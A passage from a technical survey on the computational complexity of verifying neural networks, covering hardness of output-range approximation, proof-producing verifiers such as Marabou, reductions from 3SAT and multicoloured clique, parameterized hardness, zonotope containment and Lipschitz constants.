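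### Networks that may still have short proofs

The theorem applies to a proof format used across infinitely many networks. For every polynomial p, some true bounds have no proof of length p(n) or less, where n is the combined size of the network and the bound. The theorem doesn't identify these bounds or show that their proofs must be exponentially long. It also doesn't rule out a short proof for any single network, because a checker could have that network's bound built in as an axiom. The networks that people train could all have short proofs in a suitable format.

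Even a network that encodes a large formula can have an easy proof. Suppose a formula with a thousand clauses and hundreds of variables includes the contradictory pair (X OR X OR X) and (NOT X OR NOT X OR NOT X). If we split the box at x = 0.5, interval bound propagation gives one clause of the pair the value −1 on each piece, and the other 999 clauses cannot raise the sum above 0. The propagated upper bound is therefore 0.05 on both pieces, so two passes prove that bound for the whole box, however many assignments the other variables have. The difficult cases are unsatisfiable formulas whose contradictions involve many variables at once.

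The length of a proof also depends on the format. For the function

f(x1, x2) = ½·ReLU(x1 + x2) − ½·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1),

proving that the output never exceeds 0.6 took 100 boxes with interval bound propagation. A format that allows linear inequalities needs one line. With s = x1 + x2, the first unit equals s and the second is at least s − 1, so f is at most s/2 − (s − 1)/2 = 1/2.

Cook and Reckhow compare proof systems by translating proofs between them. One system p-simulates another if a fast algorithm converts every proof in the second into a proof of the same statement in the first. If the second system is polynomially bounded, so is the first. They showed that the standard deduction systems of propositional logic p-simulate one another, but could not determine whether any of them is polynomially bounded. They could rule this out only for certain restricted systems, and conjectured that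 no proof system is polynomially bounded.

### How far above NP the problem lies

Hardness results give a lower bound on a problem's difficulty. Wang and colleagues also proved an upper bound, using the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. A problem is in Σ2 if its "yes" instances are those for which there is a short string u1 such that, for every short string u2, a fast check succeeds. For Π2, the condition is instead that for every u1 there is a u2 that makes the check succeed. Both classes contain NP and coNP, since the check can ignore one of the two strings.

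Their proof assumes that the network runs in polynomial time and that its inputs have finite precision, so that each input is a short string. The claim that the range of f is exactly [a, b] then becomes:

there are inputs x and y such that, for every input z, f(x) = a, f(y) = b and a ≤ f(z) ≤ b.

This has the form Σ2 requires. The condition on z does not involve x or y, so "for every z" can also come first, which puts the claim in Π2. The exact range is also a valid approximation, so Wang and colleagues conclude that approximating the range is in Σ2 ∩ Π2 as well.

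They write Δ2 for the intersection Σ2 ∩ Π2 and introduce the term "Δ2-intermediate" for a collection of problems that includes all of NP and coNP and stays inside Δ2. Calling range approximation Δ2-intermediate means that it is NP-hard and coNP-hard, but no harder than the problems in Δ2.

This notation can mislead because complexity theorists normally use Δ2 for a different class, P with an NP oracle. That class contains the problems a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it can call an oracle, a subroutine that answers any NP question in one step. It is contained in Σ2 ∩ Π2, but nobody knows whether the two are equal. A reader who takes Δ2 in the usual sense would therefore infer a stronger claim than the proof supports.

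The stronger claim is still true. Deciding whether [a, b] is the exact output range combines a question in NP (does some input give a, and does some input give b?) with one in coNP (do all outputs lie between a and b?). Two calls to an NP oracle are enough to answer both. One checks whether inputs with outputs a and b exist, and the other checks whether any input has an output outside [a, b].

### Binary search for the two ends

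An oracle can also find the range when a and b are not given. The following count is derived from the definitions and is not a theorem from Wang and colleagues. It uses the same assumptions about precision and running time, under which deciding whether some input has an output of at least t is in NP for any threshold t.

At the start, the maximum could be anywhere in [0, 1]. Asking the question with t = 1/2 shows which half contains it, asking again at the middle of that half leaves a quarter, and so on. After q questions the remaining interval has width 2^(−q), and its midpoint is within 2^(−q−1) of the maximum. To get within δ, it is enough that

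q ≥ log₂(1/(2δ)).

Approximating the minimum takes the same number of questions of the form "does some input have an output below t?". Approximating the range therefore takes about 2·log₂(1/(2δ)) oracle calls, with the counts for the minimum and maximum each rounded up to a whole number.

For a network with range [0.2, 0.9] and δ = 0.1, three questions per end are enough, since log₂ 5 is about 2.3. For the maximum, the answer is "yes" at thresholds 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, so the maximum lies in [0.875, 1] and the midpoint gives b = 0.9375. For the minimum, some outputs are below 0.5 and 0.25 but none is below 0.125, so the minimum lies in [0.125, 0.25] and a = 0.1875. Both estimates are well within 0.1 of the true values.

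The number of oracle calls depends on δ but not on the size of the network. An error of 0.01 takes six calls per end, and an error of 0.001 takes nine. For errors between 1/4 and 1/2, one call per end is enough. At 1/2 the formula gives zero, which matches the trivial case of the dichotomy theorem. An algorithm with an NP oracle may make polynomially many calls, but approximating the range to a fixed error takes only a constant number.

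### Whether range approximation is harder than NP-complete problems

Wang and colleagues describe range approximation as strictly harder than NP-complete problems, assuming that coNP is not contained in NP. Whether this is right depends on the kind of reduction used to compare problems.

A Karp reduction translates one instance of a problem into one instance of another with the same answer. If NP ≠ coNP, no fast Karp reduction to SAT exists for the question of whether a network's maximum is at most 1/2 − δ, given that it is otherwise above 1/2 + δ. Such a reduction would turn each network into a formula that is satisfiable exactly when the answer is "yes", so a satisfying assignment would be a short, checkable proof of the upper bound. By the Cook–Reckhow argument, if every network that meets the bound had such a proof, NP would equal coNP. This holds even though the question assumes a gap,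 because the networks built from 3SAT formulas always have one.

Cook reductions give a different result because they let an algorithm call a solver repeatedly and reverse its answers. One call to a satisfiability solver decides unsatisfiability, the standard coNP-complete problem, because a "no" answer means that the formula is unsatisfiable. Binary search solves range approximation with a few calls to the same solver, since each question about a threshold is in NP and can be translated into a satisfiability question. In the other direction, one call to a range approximator decides satisfiability. The two problems are therefore equally hard, in the sense that a polynomial-time algorithm for either would give one for the other.

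If P = NP, a network's output range can be approximated in polynomial time, just as every NP-complete problem can be solved in polynomial time. The assumption that coNP is not contained in NP concerns the length of proofs. A "yes" answer to an NP-complete problem always has a short proof, but under this assumption a correct upper bound on a network's output may not have one.

For a problem whose answer is a pair of numbers, coNP-hardness adds little to NP-hardness, because a single estimate of the maximum shows whether a formula is satisfiable or unsatisfiable.

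Some verification tasks appear to be harder than this. Sirri (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Soundness Verification for Neural Networks*, considers networks trained to recognise satisfiable 3SAT formulas. Such a network is sound if it never accepts an unsatisfiable formula, although it may reject satisfiable ones. Soundness is therefore a Π2 statement: for every formula the network accepts, there is a satisfying assignment. Sirri proves that verifying it is Π2-complete. A counterexample would be an unsatisfiable formula that the network accepts, and confirming it would require a proof of unsatisfiability as well as a run of the network, whereas a run alone is enough to confirm a counterexample to an output bound.

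### Inputs with infinitely many digits

The argument that a high output has short evidence assumes that somebody can write the input down. Real inputs may need infinitely many digits. Consider the network

f(x) = x − ReLU(1.5x − 0.5).

The network's output rises to 1/3 at x = 1/3 and falls afterwards. Every input with finitely many decimal digits gives an output below 1/3, so no such input can be used to prove that the network reaches its maximum.

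Reachability is the problem of deciding whether some permitted input to a network produces a permitted output. In *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found a gap in the argument by Katz and colleagues that this problem is in NP for ReLU networks. Katz and colleagues guessed an input and ran the network on it, but did not show that a suitable input has a short description.

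The witness can instead state, for each ReLU, whether the unit is active, passing its input on, or inactive, returning 0. Once these states are fixed, every unit computes a linear function, and the conditions on the inputs, the units and the output form a linear program, which polynomial-time algorithms can solve exactly. With n ReLUs, the witness has n bits, however complicated the input may be. In the example, the single bit "active" gives a linear program whose solution is the fraction x = 1/3.

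The finite-precision assumption of Wang and colleagues is unnecessary for ReLU networks with rational weights. The question of whether some real input gives an output of at least t is in NP, and the binary search approximates the true range over the whole box.

Sigmoid and tanh involve the exponential function, and listing the active units does not make them linear. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) examines whether any algorithm can always answer exact queries about networks with these functions, however long it takes. The paper links this question to an open problem that Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s, which is whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function.

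One direction of the link is easy. The equation y = σ(x) says the same as (e^x + 1)·y = e^x, so a network query becomes a statement of Tarski's kind, and an algorithm for those statements would decide it. For the other direction, Isac and colleagues have to express multiplication and a version of the exponential function using only activations and linear operations. They begin with the logarithm. For x between 0 and 1,

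ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x),

where σ⁻¹ and tanh⁻¹ are the inverse functions. Products then follow from ln(ab) = ln a + ln b.

The last term in the formula comes from a less common activation, ln(ReLU(x) + 1). The proof needs this term, so the equivalence with Tarski's problem holds for networks that may use this activation alongside ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. For networks with only the usual activations, a positive answer to Tarski's problem would give an algorithm, but a negative answer would not rule one out. In the simplest case, *Verisig* (2018) proves that exact reachability is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, under mild conditions on their parameters.

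Range approximation avoids the difficulty because it tolerates errors. Suppose that moving every input by at most h changes the output by at most L·h. Rounding the inputs to within δ/(2L) then changes the output by at most δ/2. A high output in the gap problem therefore stays high enough after rounding for an approximate evaluation of the network to confirm it. For L = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.1, 24 binary digits per input suffice. Even if L grows exponentially with the number of layers, the number of digits grows only linearly with the number of layers. This agrees with an earlier result, reported by Isac and colleagues, that reachability with an error tolerance is NP-complete for sigmoid, ReLU and other activations whose slopes are bounded.

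They also prove that more complicated properties reduce to a single output. If a property requires y1 ≥ 0 and y2 ≥ 0, for example, one can add the output

−ReLU(−y1) − ReLU(−y2),

which is 0 when both conditions hold and negative otherwise. The size of the new network grows only in proportion to the original network and the property. Allowing an error in the new output does not amount to allowing the same error in every unit of the network, however, and Isac and colleagues leave the relation between these two kinds of tolerance open.

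Finite precision doesn't always make verification easier. Isac and colleagues cite a result on quantized networks, which compute with numbers that have few bits. When the specification is written in terms of operations on those bits, verification is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains the whole polynomial hierarchy.

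### Verifiers that produce proofs

Verification programs can contain bugs, and most of them calculate with rounded numbers. When such a program reports that no counterexample exists, the user has to trust it unless it supplies a proof.

The form of the proof depends on how the verifier works. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of certificate:

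- a bound from a relaxation, meaning a simplified version of the network that includes all its real behaviour;
- a cover of the input box by smaller regions, with a bound for each;
- a refutation, which shows that no combination of active and inactive units is consistent with a violation;
- a set that contains all reachable outputs, calculated forwards through the layers.

Many tools combine them. The verifier α,β-CROWN, for instance, splits a problem into pieces and calculates relaxation bounds on each. Any of the four that has a fast checker is a proof format in the sense of Cook and Reckhow, so if coNP is not contained in NP, it needs long proofs for some networks.

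Isac, Barrett and colleagues built their 2022 system into the verifier Marabou, which combines linear programming with case distinctions. Marabou assumes that a counterexample exists and tries to derive a contradiction. If the linear conditions alone do not produce one, it picks a ReLU and splits the problem into the active and inactive cases. These splits form a tree, and the property holds if every branch ends in a contradiction.

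A small network from their paper shows what the proof contains. The inputs satisfy 2 ≤ x1 ≤ 3 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, the first unit computes f1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), and the output is y = ReLU(−2·f1). The claim is that y never lies between 0.25 and 0.5. The proof tree has three leaves:

1. The first unit is inactive, so x1 − x2 ≤ 0. But x1 − x2 is at least 2 − 1 = 1.
2. The first unit is active and the second is inactive, so y = 0. But y is at least 0.25 by assumption.
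3. Both units are active, so −2·f1 ≥ 0. But f1 = x1 − x2, so −2·f1 = −2x1 + 2x2, which is at most −4 + 2 = −2.

For the first and third leaves, the proof stores one multiplier for each linear equation in the problem. Multiplying each equation by its multiplier and adding the results gives an equation that the bounds on the variables make impossible. In the third leaf, the multipliers −2, 1, 0, −2 and 0 give −2x1 + 2x2 − b2 = 0, where b2 is the input of the second unit. The left-hand side is at most −2, so it can't be 0. Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem on linear inequalities, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever linear conditions contradict each other.

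Marabou can avoid some case distinctions by tightening bounds first. In the example, x1 − x2 ≥ 1 already excludes the first leaf. Storing a separate proof for each of the thousands of tightened bounds would take too much memory, so for each variable Marabou keeps one list of multipliers for the current lower bound and another for the current upper bound. Some tightenings rely on the shape of ReLU and do not follow from linear equations. For instance, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, so is its input. The proof records each of these steps as a lemma, with the rule that justifies it.

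The checker walks through the tree, confirms that each split covers both cases, checks the lemmas and recalculates the combination at every leaf. It does no search or division. Each leaf needs only one multiplier per equation, so the length of the proof depends mainly on the number of leaves and lemmas.

Isac and colleagues tested the system on the 45 collision-avoidance networks of Katz and colleagues, with four properties for each. Marabou found no counterexample in 113 of the 180 queries. The proofs for these 113 had more than 1.46 million leaves, an average of about 13,000 per query. The checker accepted every leaf in 97 of the queries and rejected 77 leaves in the rest, roughly one in 19,000 overall. The researchers passed the rejected leaves to cvc5, a solver with more reliable arithmetic. It confirmed each contradiction in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's conclusions were correct despite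 the errors in its recorded proofs.

Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. Checking was faster than solving "by a factor of 66.5% on average", which could mean that it took a third of the time or two thirds. These figures come from experiments run without the bound-tightening steps that the system could not yet record. Marabou also simplified each problem before proof production began, so the proofs do not cover the simplification.

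Later work has tried to make the checker more trustworthy. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) implements a checker for these proofs in a theorem prover and includes a machine-checked proof of the part of Farkas' lemma that the checker relies on. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) checks certificates with exact fractions. To prove that a linear expression g·x is at most β whenever Ax ≤ b, its certificate lists multipliers λ, and the checker only has to confirm that λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = gᵀ and λᵀb ≤ β. The system can also merge bounds from the two branches of a split into one lemma for their parent node.

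Other work has made the proofs smaller. Marabou records lemmas as it finds them, and many are not used in the final contradiction. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, start from the contradiction at each leaf and trace which bounds it uses. A positive coefficient in the combined equation uses the variable's upper bound, and a negative one uses its lower bound. The method traces these bounds back to the lemmas that produced them, repeats the process for those lemmas, and deletes any lemma it doesn't reach. A further step looks for unnecessary dependencies among those that remain.

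On several benchmarks, their best algorithm reduced average proof size by 37% to 82% and average checking time by 30% to 88%. It added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

These savings don't affect the number of leaves, since every leaf still needs its own contradiction. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the size of Marabou's proofs depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of units. An 82% reduction makes a proof between five and six times smaller, but three more levels of splitting can make the tree eight times larger.

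## Hardness for shallow networks, few inputs and relative error

Wang and colleagues use ReLU networks with six hidden layers and one input for each variable of a Boolean formula. Researchers have also studied smaller networks, which might be easier to analyse. Most of the hardness remains for networks with one hidden layer, few inputs or few units per layer, but it depends on whether the permitted error is a fixed amount or a fraction of the maximum.

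### Exact questions with one hidden layer

The NP-hardness proof that Katz and colleagues gave in 2017 for exact questions about ReLU networks relies on an extra gadget that should force every input close to 0 or 1. For a small ε, the gadget computes

z = ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1),

and the reduction requires z to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange point out that this excludes nothing. At x = 2ε both ReLUs return 0, and for any ε up to 1/2, every x in [0,1] gives a z between 0 and ε. They use a different gadget,

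ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which equals |x − ½| − ½ and is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. Requiring it to be 0 repairs the proof.

They also prove hardness for a network with a single hidden layer and one output, a result already in their conference paper, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the output is

y = Σ |x_i − ½| − Σ ReLU(1 − p − q − r),

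where the first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses, and p, q and r are the literal values of a clause. This takes 2n + m ReLUs. The first sum is at most n/2 and reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. At such a point, each true clause subtracts 0 and each false clause subtracts 1. The output therefore reaches n/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

The guaranteed gap again shrinks relative to the output scale as the formula grows, so this construction proves hardness only for exact questions.

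Sälzer and Lange also show that the hardness doesn't depend on special weights. For any positive numbers c and d, exact questions remain NP-hard for networks whose weights and biases all come from the set {−c, 0, d}. The proof represents true as 1/c and false as −d/c². It uses a separate construction with eight layers and many outputs, so it does not prove hardness for networks with one hidden layer and three weight values.

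The hardness doesn't come from the shape of the input region either. In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove that verification is coNP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output on every input set that contains an open set, such as a small ball.

### The smallest adversarial change

Weng and colleagues (2018) studied how to approximate a different quantity, the smallest change to an input that can push the network's output across a decision threshold. Froese, Grillo and Skutella report that Weng and colleagues proved this approximation is hard for networks with one output and an unlimited number of layers.

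This does not imply that the range is hard to approximate, because the error is in the input and not in the output. Take two networks on [0,1],

f(x) = 0.499 + 0.02x and g(x) = 0.499 + 0.002x,

with a decision threshold of 0.5 and a starting input of 0. The smallest change that reaches the threshold is 0.05 for f and 0.5 for g, a tenfold difference. But all outputs of both networks lie between 0.499 and 0.519, so a = b = 0.5 is a correct range estimate for both, even with δ = 0.02. A solver for range approximation could give the same answer for the two networks and provide no way to tell the two distances apart.

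### From cliques to networks

A clique in a graph is a set of nodes in which an edge joins every pair. In the multicoloured clique problem, every node has one of k colours, and the question is whether the graph has a clique with exactly one node of each colour. This problem is NP-hard. Froese and colleagues translate it into a question about a network with one hidden layer and k inputs, each of which selects a node of one colour.

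1. Give every node a positive integer as its label, such that all sums of two labels are different. A set of numbers with this property is called a Sidon set. A greedy method always adds the smallest number that keeps the sums different, which gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, 21 and so on. The labels grow no faster than the cube of the number of nodes, so they take few digits to write.
2. For each colour, build a function of that colour's input with a narrow spike at each of its node labels. The spike has height 1 at the label and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/8.
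3. For each pair of colours, build a function of the sum of their two inputs, with a spike wherever the sum equals the label sum of an edge between those colours. This spike has height 1 and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/4.
4. Add up all these functions.

Three ReLUs are enough for each spike. If t is the distance past the label, the node spike is

ReLU(8t + 1) − ReLU(16t) + ReLU(8t − 1),

and the edge spike has the same form with 4, 8 and 4 in place of 8, 16 and 8. A graph with V nodes and E edges therefore needs 3(V + E) ReLUs. Froese and colleagues call the node functions "penalty functions" because an input that is far from every label of its colour loses a point, and the edge functions "spike functions".

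Each pair of labels needs a different sum because the network has only one hidden layer. Each ReLU receives a single weighted sum of the inputs, so the network can't first identify two nodes and then look up whether an edge joins them. If the labels form a Sidon set, the sum of two labels identifies the pair of nodes.

For example, suppose the red nodes have labels 1 and 2, the green nodes 4 and 8, and the blue nodes 13 and 21. Let the edges be 1–4, 1–13, 4–13 and 2–8. At the input (1, 4, 13), all three node functions equal 1. The pairwise sums are 5, 14 and 17, and each is the sum of the labels of an edge, so the three edge functions also equal 1 and the output is 6. If we delete the edge 1–13, the output at this input drops to 5, and no other input gives more than 5.

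In general there are k node functions and k(k − 1)/2 edge functions, each with values from 0 to 1. If the graph has a multicoloured clique, the labels of its nodes make every function equal to 1, and the maximum is

T = k + k(k − 1)/2.

If it has no such clique, the maximum is at most T − 1. An output above T − 1 would require all T functions to be above 0, since a single zero would limit the total to T − 1. Each input would then be within 1/8 of a node label, so the sum of any two inputs would be within 1/4 of the sum of their labels. The edge function for that pair would also be positive, which is possible this close to the sum of the labels only if the two nodes share an edge, so the selected nodes would form a clique.

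### Few inputs

The clique reduction needs one input for each colour, however many nodes the graph has. The networks of Wang and colleagues need one input for each variable, so they do not show how hard it is to analyse a network with five or ten inputs and thousands of units. This case matters because practitioners often assume that high-dimensional data lie near a low-dimensional surface.

Parameterized complexity studies such cases by measuring running time in terms of two quantities, here the length N of the network's description and the number of inputs d. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm solves it in g(d)·N^c steps, where g can be any function and the exponent c doesn't depend on d. For N = 1,000 and d = 10, an algorithm that takes 2^d·N² steps needs about a billion, while one that takes N^d steps needs 10^30.

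Some questions about networks are tractable in this sense. A layer is injective if different inputs always produce different outputs. Froese, Grillo and Skutella prove that deciding whether a single ReLU layer is injective is coNP-complete, but they give an algorithm whose running time is (d + 1)^d times a fixed power of the description length.

Deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever has a positive output appears to be harder. Subtracting T − 1 from the output of the clique network gives a network g whose maximum is 1 if the graph has a multicoloured clique and at most 0 otherwise. A fixed-parameter algorithm for positivity would therefore detect multicoloured cliques in f(k)·N^c steps for some function f. The class W[1] contains clique and other problems that researchers generally believe have no such algorithms. A problem is W[1]-hard if a fixed-parameter algorithm for it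 would give one for every problem in W[1]. Multicoloured clique is W[1]-hard with respect to k, so positivity is W[1]-hard with respect to d.

A stronger assumption gives a bound on the exponent. The Exponential Time Hypothesis says that no algorithm solves 3SAT with n variables in 2^o(n) steps, where o(n) stands for any quantity that becomes negligible compared with n as n grows. It implies that P ≠ NP, and also that nobody can find cliques of size k in ρ(k)·N^o(k) steps for any function ρ. Because the reduction turns k colours into a number of inputs proportional to k, Froese and colleagues conclude that no algorithm decides positivity in

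ρ(d)·N^o(d)

steps, unless the hypothesis is false. The exponent of N has to grow at least linearly with d, and simple enumeration of the network's linear pieces already achieves linear growth for a fixed number of layers.

For any fixed number of inputs and layers, the problem can still be solved in polynomial time, but the degree of the polynomial grows as inputs are added. It may be manageable with two or three inputs but not with twenty, and an image has far more than twenty pixels.

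The problem gets harder with more hidden layers. Froese and colleagues show that positivity for h hidden layers is W[h]-hard with respect to d, where W[1] is the lowest class in the hierarchy W[1], W[2], W[3] and so on. Their proof for two or more hidden layers is simpler than the clique reduction because the additional layers can directly evaluate a formula's alternating ANDs and ORs.

A single input is enough for NP-hardness if the number of layers is unlimited. Froese and colleagues, like Bournez and colleagues, encode an assignment in the digits of one number. Froese and colleagues write the number in base n, and each digit is the index of one of the k variables set to true. Each of the first k hidden layers extracts one digit, and the remaining layers check whether the chosen variables satisfy the formula.

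### Narrow and repeated networks

Bournez and colleagues study how few units per layer a network can have while still being hard to verify. They compare a network to a program, and its width to the number of real-valued registers the program has. They find that verification becomes hard at essentially the width where networks begin to be expressive, so limiting the width alone doesn't make verification tractable.

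Feeding a network's output back into it as the next input makes verification even harder. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) studies the problem of finding the lowest output of such a system over all permitted starting inputs and all steps up to a limit T, using ReLU networks with four units per layer. Approximating this minimum within any fixed error below 1/4 is NP-hard if T is written in unary, as a string of T marks. If T is written in binary, a short description can specify an exponential number of steps, and the problem becomes NEXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose "yes" answers have exponentially long proofs that can be checked in exponential time. With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can solve the problem.

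### Relative error

A multiplicative approximation with factor c estimates a positive maximum M by a number between M/c and c·M. With c = 2, for example, an estimate for a maximum of 10 can be from 5 to 20. The estimate is always positive if the maximum is positive, and it must be 0 or less if the maximum is 0 or less.

Any such approximation therefore decides whether a network's output is ever positive. The maximum of the network g is 1 if the graph has a multicoloured clique and at most 0 otherwise, so for every factor c, the sign of the estimate shows whether such a clique exists. Froese and colleagues use this to show that approximation within every multiplicative factor is NP-hard and W[1]-hard with respect to d, even for one hidden layer. The bound from the Exponential Time Hypothesis also applies.

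The result depends on where zero lies on the output scale. Before we subtract T − 1, the clique network f has a maximum of either T or at most T − 1. For three colours these values are 6 and 5, which an estimate within a factor of 1.05 can distinguish but one within a factor of 2 can't. Subtracting T − 1 turns them into 1 and 0, which makes their ratio infinite, although they still differ by 1. With ten colours, T is 55 and the outputs of g lie between −54 and 1. A user who measures errors relative to that range may not care whether the maximum is 0 or 1.

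### Fixed error with one hidden layer

Range approximation allows a fixed additive error on outputs between 0 and 1. To compare the clique construction with it, divide the output of f by T, which equals k(k + 1)/2. The two possible maxima are then at least

2/(k(k + 1))

apart. This gap is 1/6 for three colours, 1/55 for ten and 1/5050 for a hundred. An estimate can be sure to tell the cases apart only if its error is below half the gap. An error of 0.1 is too large as soon as there are three colours, and with two colours the problem only asks whether an edge joins two nodes of different colours. The clique network with one hidden layer therefore doesn't prove that approximation is hard for any fixed δ.

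Adding one more ReLU solves this but requires a second hidden layer. The network ReLU(f − T + 1) has a maximum of 1 if the graph has a multicoloured clique and equals 0 everywhere if it doesn't. Froese and colleagues use this step to show that it is hard to decide whether a network is zero everywhere. It also follows that range approximation for two hidden layers is W[1]-hard with respect to the number of inputs for every δ below 1/2. The output is already between 0 and 1, and rescaling the inputs turns the box that contains all the labels into [0,1]^k.

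With only one hidden layer, a gap of constant size has to come from the source problem. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, builds such a network from a 3SAT formula. For each clause with literal values p, q and r, it adds

⅔·[ReLU(p − ½) + ReLU(q − ½) + ReLU(r − ½)] − ReLU((p + q + r)/3 − ⅓).

If one literal is true and the others are false, the first part is 1/3 and the second is 0. With two or three true literals, the first part grows to 2/3 or 1, but the last ReLU subtracts the excess, so a true clause always contributes 1/3. A false clause contributes 0. If every input is 0.5, a clause contributes −1/6, so undecided inputs earn nothing. Soltanalian proves that rounding each input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, and therefore

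max f = (m − u)/3,

where m is the number of clauses and u is the smallest number of clauses that an assignment can leave false.

The paper uses this formula for exact verification, but the formula also gives a result for additive error. The outputs lie between −m/6 and m/3, an interval of length m/2. Johan Håstad proved that the fraction c in the PCP theorem's gap between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas can be any number above 7/8. The maximum output is m/3 in the satisfiable case and at most c·m/3 in the unsatisfiable case. After rescaling the outputs to [0,1], the gap approaches 1/12 as c approaches 7/8, so range approximation is NP-hard for one hidden layer whenever δ is below 1/24. This calculation does not show whether the problem is hard for errors between 1/24 and 1/2. It also does not cover networks with few inputs, because the network again has one input per variable.

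Soltanalian describes an even simpler network for graphs. It adds up |x_i − x_j| over all edges, using two ReLUs for each edge. Its maximum over the box is the size of the largest cut, which is the largest number of edges that can run between two groups when we split the nodes between them. For a triangle the maximum is 2, since at least one edge has both ends in the same group. The largest cut always contains at least half of the edges, and approximating it within some constant factor is NP-hard, so dividing the output by the number of edges again leaves a constant gap. The network is convex (its plot never bends downwards), so it is easy to minimise over a box even though its maximum is hard to approximate.

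### Random noise in the weights

Networks built from formulas have very regular weights, so Soltanalian tests whether verification remains hard when the weights are slightly disturbed. An adversary chooses a network, and then independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2^(−11), about 0.0005, is added to every weight and bias and the results are rounded. Soltanalian's theorem is that no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time on all such networks unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm that is usually right.

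For the formulas used in the proof, the maximum is at least m/60 above or below the verification threshold, where m is the number of clauses. The noise can also shift the output by an amount proportional to m, but at this noise level the shift is very unlikely to reach m/60. For m of at least 64, the noise changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). If the gap between the maximum and the threshold had stayed constant as the network grew, the same noise would eventually have exceeded it.

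This is a single-author technical report, and its acknowledgements disclose substantial use of language models to explore the proof and draft the text. The formula for the maximum has a short proof that can be checked by hand. The formula also agreed with independent exact optimisation to within 10^(−14) on 18 random formulas. But the result concerns adversarially chosen networks, so it doesn't show that trained networks are hard to verify.

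### Networks as pairs of zonotopes

Positivity is equivalent to a geometric problem about zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points we get by adding one point from each of several line segments that start at the origin. The other endpoint of each segment is called a generator. In the plane, the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the unit square.

Consider a network with one hidden layer and no biases,

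g(x) = Σ ReLU(w_i·x) − Σ ReLU(v_j·x),

where w·x is the weighted sum of the inputs x with weights w. Any positive factor on a ReLU can move inside it, so every bias-free network with one hidden layer has this form. Let Z⁺ be the zonotope with generators w_i and Z⁻ the one with generators v_j. The first sum is the largest value of y·x over all points y in Z⁺, because each segment contributes its endpoint if w_i·x is positive and the origin otherwise. The second sum is the same quantity for Z⁻. The value g(x) therefore measures how much further Z⁺ extends than Z⁻ in the direction x.

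The output g is positive somewhere exactly when Z⁺ is not contained in Z⁻. If Z⁺ lies inside Z⁻, it extends no further than Z⁻ in any direction, so g is never positive. If some point of Z⁺ lies outside Z⁻, a line (or a hyperplane, in higher dimensions) separates that point from Z⁻, and g is positive in the direction perpendicular to that line.

For a two-dimensional example, let Z⁻ be the unit square and let Z⁺ have the single generator (1, 1), which makes it the diagonal of the square. The network is

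g(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2),

and it is never positive because the diagonal lies inside the square. If we change the generator to (1, 1.5), the segment leaves the square through its top side. The first term becomes ReLU(x1 + 1.5·x2), and at (0, 1), the upward direction, the output is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

The clique network has biases, so Froese and colleagues remove them before using this equivalence. They add one input y, then multiply each hidden-layer bias by y and the output bias by |y|. Setting y = 1 gives the original network, and they show that negative values of y create no new positive outputs. The network now has k + 1 inputs, so deciding whether one zonotope is not contained in another is W[1]-hard with respect to the dimension. Researchers in robotics and control had studied zonotope containment for its own sake, and the reduction shows that low dimension doesn't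 make it tractable either.

### Lipschitz constants

The Lipschitz constant L of a network is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in input that causes it. Moving the input by a distance of at most r therefore changes the output by at most L·r, so an upper bound on L gives a valid, though possibly loose, bound on the range. For a ReLU network, L is the length of the largest gradient among the network's linear pieces. The value of L depends on how we measure distance. The Lp norm of a vector is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of its entries' absolute values, so the L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the entries.

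Virmaux and Scaman (2018) proved that computing the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is NP-hard for one hidden layer. Froese and colleagues extend this to every positive p, including infinity, and show that the problem is W[1]-hard with respect to the number of inputs. They reuse the clique network f and add an input y that shifts all the others at once:

h(x, y) = f(x1 + T·y, …, xk + T·y).

On the rising side of a node spike, the slope in the direction of y is 8T. An edge spike has slope 4 in each of its two inputs, so its slope in that direction is also 8T. If the graph has a multicoloured clique, all T functions can rise together and the slope reaches 8T². Otherwise, at every point, at least one of them is flat, and the Lipschitz constant is at most 8T² − 8. For three colours, the slope reaches 288 if there is a clique, and the Lipschitz constant is at most 280 if there isn't.

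Jordan and Dimakis (2020) proved that, for networks with two hidden layers, it is NP-hard to approximate the Lipschitz constant in the L1 and L∞ norms within a factor of about N^(1−ε) for any ε > 0, where N is the length of the network's description. Adding one more ReLU makes approximation within any factor NP-hard. The network ReLU(f − T + 1) is either zero everywhere, with Lipschitz constant 0, or not constant, with a positive Lipschitz constant, so a multiplicative approximation would again reveal whether the graph has the clique.

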